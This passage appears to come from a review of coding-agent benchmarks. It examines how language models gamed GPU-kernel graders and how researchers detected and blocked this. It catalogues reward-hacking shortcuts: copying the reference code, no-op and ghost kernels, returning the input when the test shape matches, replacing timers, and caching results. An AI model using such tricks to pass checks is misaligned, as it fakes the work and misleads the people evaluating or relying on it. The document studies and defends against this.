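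A maintainer's standard covers much that a behavioural test misses, but FrontierCode 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench, unlike ProgramBench, test agents on changes to existing software. Agents can see from the surrounding project where files go, how long functions tend to be and which helpers they can reuse, much as they could from a skeleton. A high score therefore shows that an agent can fit its work into somebody else's design, but not that it can produce a good design of its own.

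An evaluator could add two steps to ProgramBench to test whether agents write compact programs by choice and whether those programs are harder to extend. In the first step, the evaluator would tell half of the agents at the start that other programmers will maintain their code for years. If those agents wrote more modular programs and passed as many tests, the compact style was a choice, not a limit on their ability. In the second step, a fresh agent would add the same new feature to each finished program and to the human-written original, and hidden tests would check the result from the command line. If a program were poorly designed, the feature would take more work to add or would break something else. The evaluator would not have to decide in advance how many files a good program should have.

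## Cases where agents satisfied the template without doing the task

A grader that checks only a program's behaviour can miss bad design and can also accept a program for which the agent did none of the work. Passing without doing the work is especially easy when the prompt already contains a working answer, as it does in many GPU programming tests.

### A working answer in the prompt

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, ask language models to speed up 250 pieces of working code by writing better kernels. Each piece is a class called `Model`, written with PyTorch, a popular library for building AI systems. The language model has to write a replacement called `ModelNew` that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs but runs faster. In simplified form, a task looks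 like this:

```python
class Model(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x)             # turn negative numbers into zero

def get_inputs():
    return [torch.rand(4096, 4096)]      # random numbers between 0 and 1
```

`Model` is a starter solution, but it also defines the right answer. The grader runs both classes on five sets of random inputs and accepts `ModelNew` if the outputs match. Then it times them. This answer would therefore count as correct:

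```python
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x)
```

A copy of the PyTorch code gains little on KernelBench's main measure, the share of tasks on which the new code is both correct and faster, but it can earn a high score in training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers so that the model produces more of them. A wrong kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. By that formula, a copy scores about 1.3 and a genuine kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch scores 0.8, so a model that can't yet beat PyTorch scores highest by copying it.

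In early experiments, a small model often copied the reference code or inherited from the reference class. Sometimes it wrote a broken kernel and added a fallback that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. Baronio and colleagues think these were probably the only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced them.

### Six shortcuts

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of shortcut observed in a similar project, where a model had to write kernels in Triton, a language for GPU programming.

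| Shortcut | What the program does | Does a custom kernel run? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation that it should replace | No |
| Identity kernel | Gets the answer from PyTorch, then runs a kernel that only copies it | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels only to add zero or multiply by one | Yes |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores the result | Yes |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
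| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | No |

All six programs can produce the right output because PyTorch does the actual computation. They can also have the expected class name, inputs and outputs. A grader that also checked whether the file contains a kernel would reject only the program without one.

Golatkar and colleagues' theorem implies that more output tests wouldn't help. To enforce the instruction to write a kernel, the grader has to read the code or watch it run.

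Whether an answer is a shortcut also depends on the instructions. In KernelBench, Ouyang and colleagues let the model choose which operations to optimise. Baronio and colleagues wanted their models to replace every operation, but even the stronger one sometimes wrote kernels for the simple steps and left the slow one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Under KernelBench's original rules, that answer would be unambitious but legitimate.

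### When the template reveals the test data

KernelBench's prompt includes `get_inputs`, which shows the model how the grader will generate the test data. Ouyang and colleagues have good reason to include it, because the best kernel depends on the size and type of the data. But the function also reveals the range of values. In the task above, `torch.rand` never produces a negative number, so turning negative numbers into zero changes nothing.

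*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 had written a program that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned the input unchanged. The grader recorded a 374-fold speedup.

Zhang and colleagues keep the shape and change the values in their hidden tests. A different shape wouldn't have exposed the trick, because the program then switched to a correct kernel. The tests use the original numbers and then those numbers tripled, divided by 100, and with their signs reversed. A kernel has to pass all four. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures.

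They argue that removing `get_inputs` from every prompt would also prevent legitimate optimisation. One GPT-5.5 kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it assumed the data had exactly 64 channels, as the prompt specified. Programmers often tailor kernels to a particular size. An evaluator could still allow this optimisation by giving the sizes and types in the prompt but not the range of values.

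### Faults in the tests, the timing and the tasks

Some wrong or misleadingly fast programs pass for reasons unrelated to the template. Baronio and colleagues found one such reason in KernelBench's test code. The grader ran the reference program immediately before the model's kernel, and the kernel's output could reuse the memory that still held the reference program's answers. A kernel that calculated only half of the results could then pass, because the other half was already in memory. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the model's kernel first.

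A model could benefit from this fault without detecting it, and the fault would exist even if the prompt contained no code. The weak tests in SWE-bench Pro similarly accept unfinished work.

KernelBench also timed PyTorch with TF32 turned off. TF32 is a fast mode for multiplying matrices on recent Nvidia GPUs, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, so a kernel could look much faster merely by using it. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch and added their hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, turning on TF32 alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden tests to catch shortcuts lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

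Three of KernelBench's tasks were faulty because their reference programs always output zeros. GPT-5.5 found this and returned zeros directly, for speedups of 34x, 71x and 235x. Those programs are correct, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks. Tehrani and colleagues also removed tasks that a model could solve without doing the intended calculation.

| Where the fault lies | What goes wrong | Remedy |
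|---|---|---|
| Template | The prompt contains code that already gives the right answer | Check which code does the work |
| Template | The prompt reveals the range of test values | Test with other values |
| Test code | The kernel's output reuses memory that holds the right answers | Run the kernel before the reference program |
| Timing | PyTorch runs with a standard fast mode turned off | Turn the mode on |
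| Task | The right answer is always zero | Drop the task |

### Checking where the answer came from

Baronio and colleagues used simple text rules as a defence. An answer scored 0 if it used PyTorch's own operations or contained the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. These rules are easy to apply and block the shortcuts the researchers had seen, but they also reject any genuine kernel whose code includes one of those words.

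Tehrani and colleagues use a checker that starts at the main class, follows every name the class mentions, and requires at least one custom kernel to turn up. This catches a forgotten kernel if the program has no others, but probably not a ghost optimisation, because the kernel's name appears in the branch that never runs. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a runtime check that rejects a program if no Triton kernel runs. That should catch the ghost optimisation, but a kernel that only adds zero would still pass. Tehrani and colleagues also have GPT-5 read the code for known and new shortcuts, to catch what their first check misses.

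*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, combines several defences. Each of its 53 tasks is worth 100 points: 20 for code that compiles, 30 for correct results and up to 50 for speed. Matching the speed of Huawei's existing code earns 25 of the 50 speed points, so a submission that secretly called that code could score 75.

The rules forbid this, and the grader checks for it while the submission runs. It awards speed points only if it can attribute the work to the submitted kernel, so a disguised call that evaded every other check would score at most 50. The grader also runs each task in a fresh process, which makes it harder to reuse stored answers.

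Each task has 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones. The hidden cases protect against memorised answers but not against copying Huawei's own code, which should give the right result on any input. One remaining gap is that the grader can't trace where precompiled code came from, so a person has to review submissions that load it. Gao and colleagues don't report how often any of the defences caught a shortcut.

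*RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen et al., 2026) tests kernels inside real software. Its 31 tasks come from changes developers made to PyTorch and other software for running AI models. The prompt still gives the definition of the function to write, but the grader installs the finished kernel in the original software. Besides running ordinary tests of the kernel, the grader checks whether an AI model that uses it still does as well on a standard benchmark. A separate program measures how long that model takes to respond. Hiding work from an ordinary timer therefore gains nothing, because the hidden work still delays the response.

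On average, five models passed all the ordinary tests on 43.2% of tasks but met the full standard on only 18.7%. This gap doesn't measure how often the models cheated. In one case, a kernel added numbers in an order that varied from run to run and didn't always round the results to the same number format as the original. The errors were too small to fail an ordinary test, but they built up over thousands of steps and made the AI model that used the kernel worse at maths problems.

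An agent that does nothing may still pass under this method. In about 42% of the tasks, the agent must write a faster version of an existing kernel, and its solution passes if the whole system runs at least 98% as fast as it does with the developers' version. If the developers' change made the system less than 2% faster, the old kernel could pass. An evaluator can find such tasks by grading the unchanged code.

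### How often it happens

Tehrani and colleagues give examples of their six shortcuts but no counts, and Baronio and colleagues say only that copying was frequent in their small model. These reports show that the shortcuts exist and that training can encourage them, but not how common they are in an ordinary evaluation, where the model gets no reward for them.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, does provide counts. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

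| Most common exploits | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing correct results and reusing them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

These exploits target how the grader measures time and checks results, and none consists of returning the reference code. The 14.5% is therefore a poor measure of how often models exploit a template. It also leaves out any exploits the checks missed.

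Zhang and colleagues' figures are more relevant. Their hidden tests affected 14% of KernelBench's problems, but this isn't a rate of cheating either, because the tests also reject kernels with ordinary numerical errors. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged six, and the researchers judged four of these (0.9% of the 453) to be genuine hacks.

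Even that 0.9% depends on judgement. One of the four kernels multiplies a long row of numbers and stops when the running product reaches zero. This is arguably a legitimate optimisation, since the product will stay at zero whatever ordinary numbers follow. Another reads a list of values along the wrong axis, which looks more like a bug than a trick. It passed because the task averages about a billion random entries, and the mistake barely changes the result. On the other hand, the figure excludes eight kernels that only Claude flagged, although Zhang and colleagues agree that the mathematics in those kernels was wrong.

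The researchers then removed the test inputs and settings from the prompts for the four hacks and had the models try again, and none of the hacks recurred. This is weak evidence that the prompt had caused them, because the researchers had chosen those four answers because they were hacks, and a second attempt with the original prompt might not have repeated them either. A better test would run many attempts at every task with both prompts and count the shortcuts under each. Agents would probably still take some shortcuts without the template, since ProgramBench's agents had no skeleton and still looked up source code when they had internet access.
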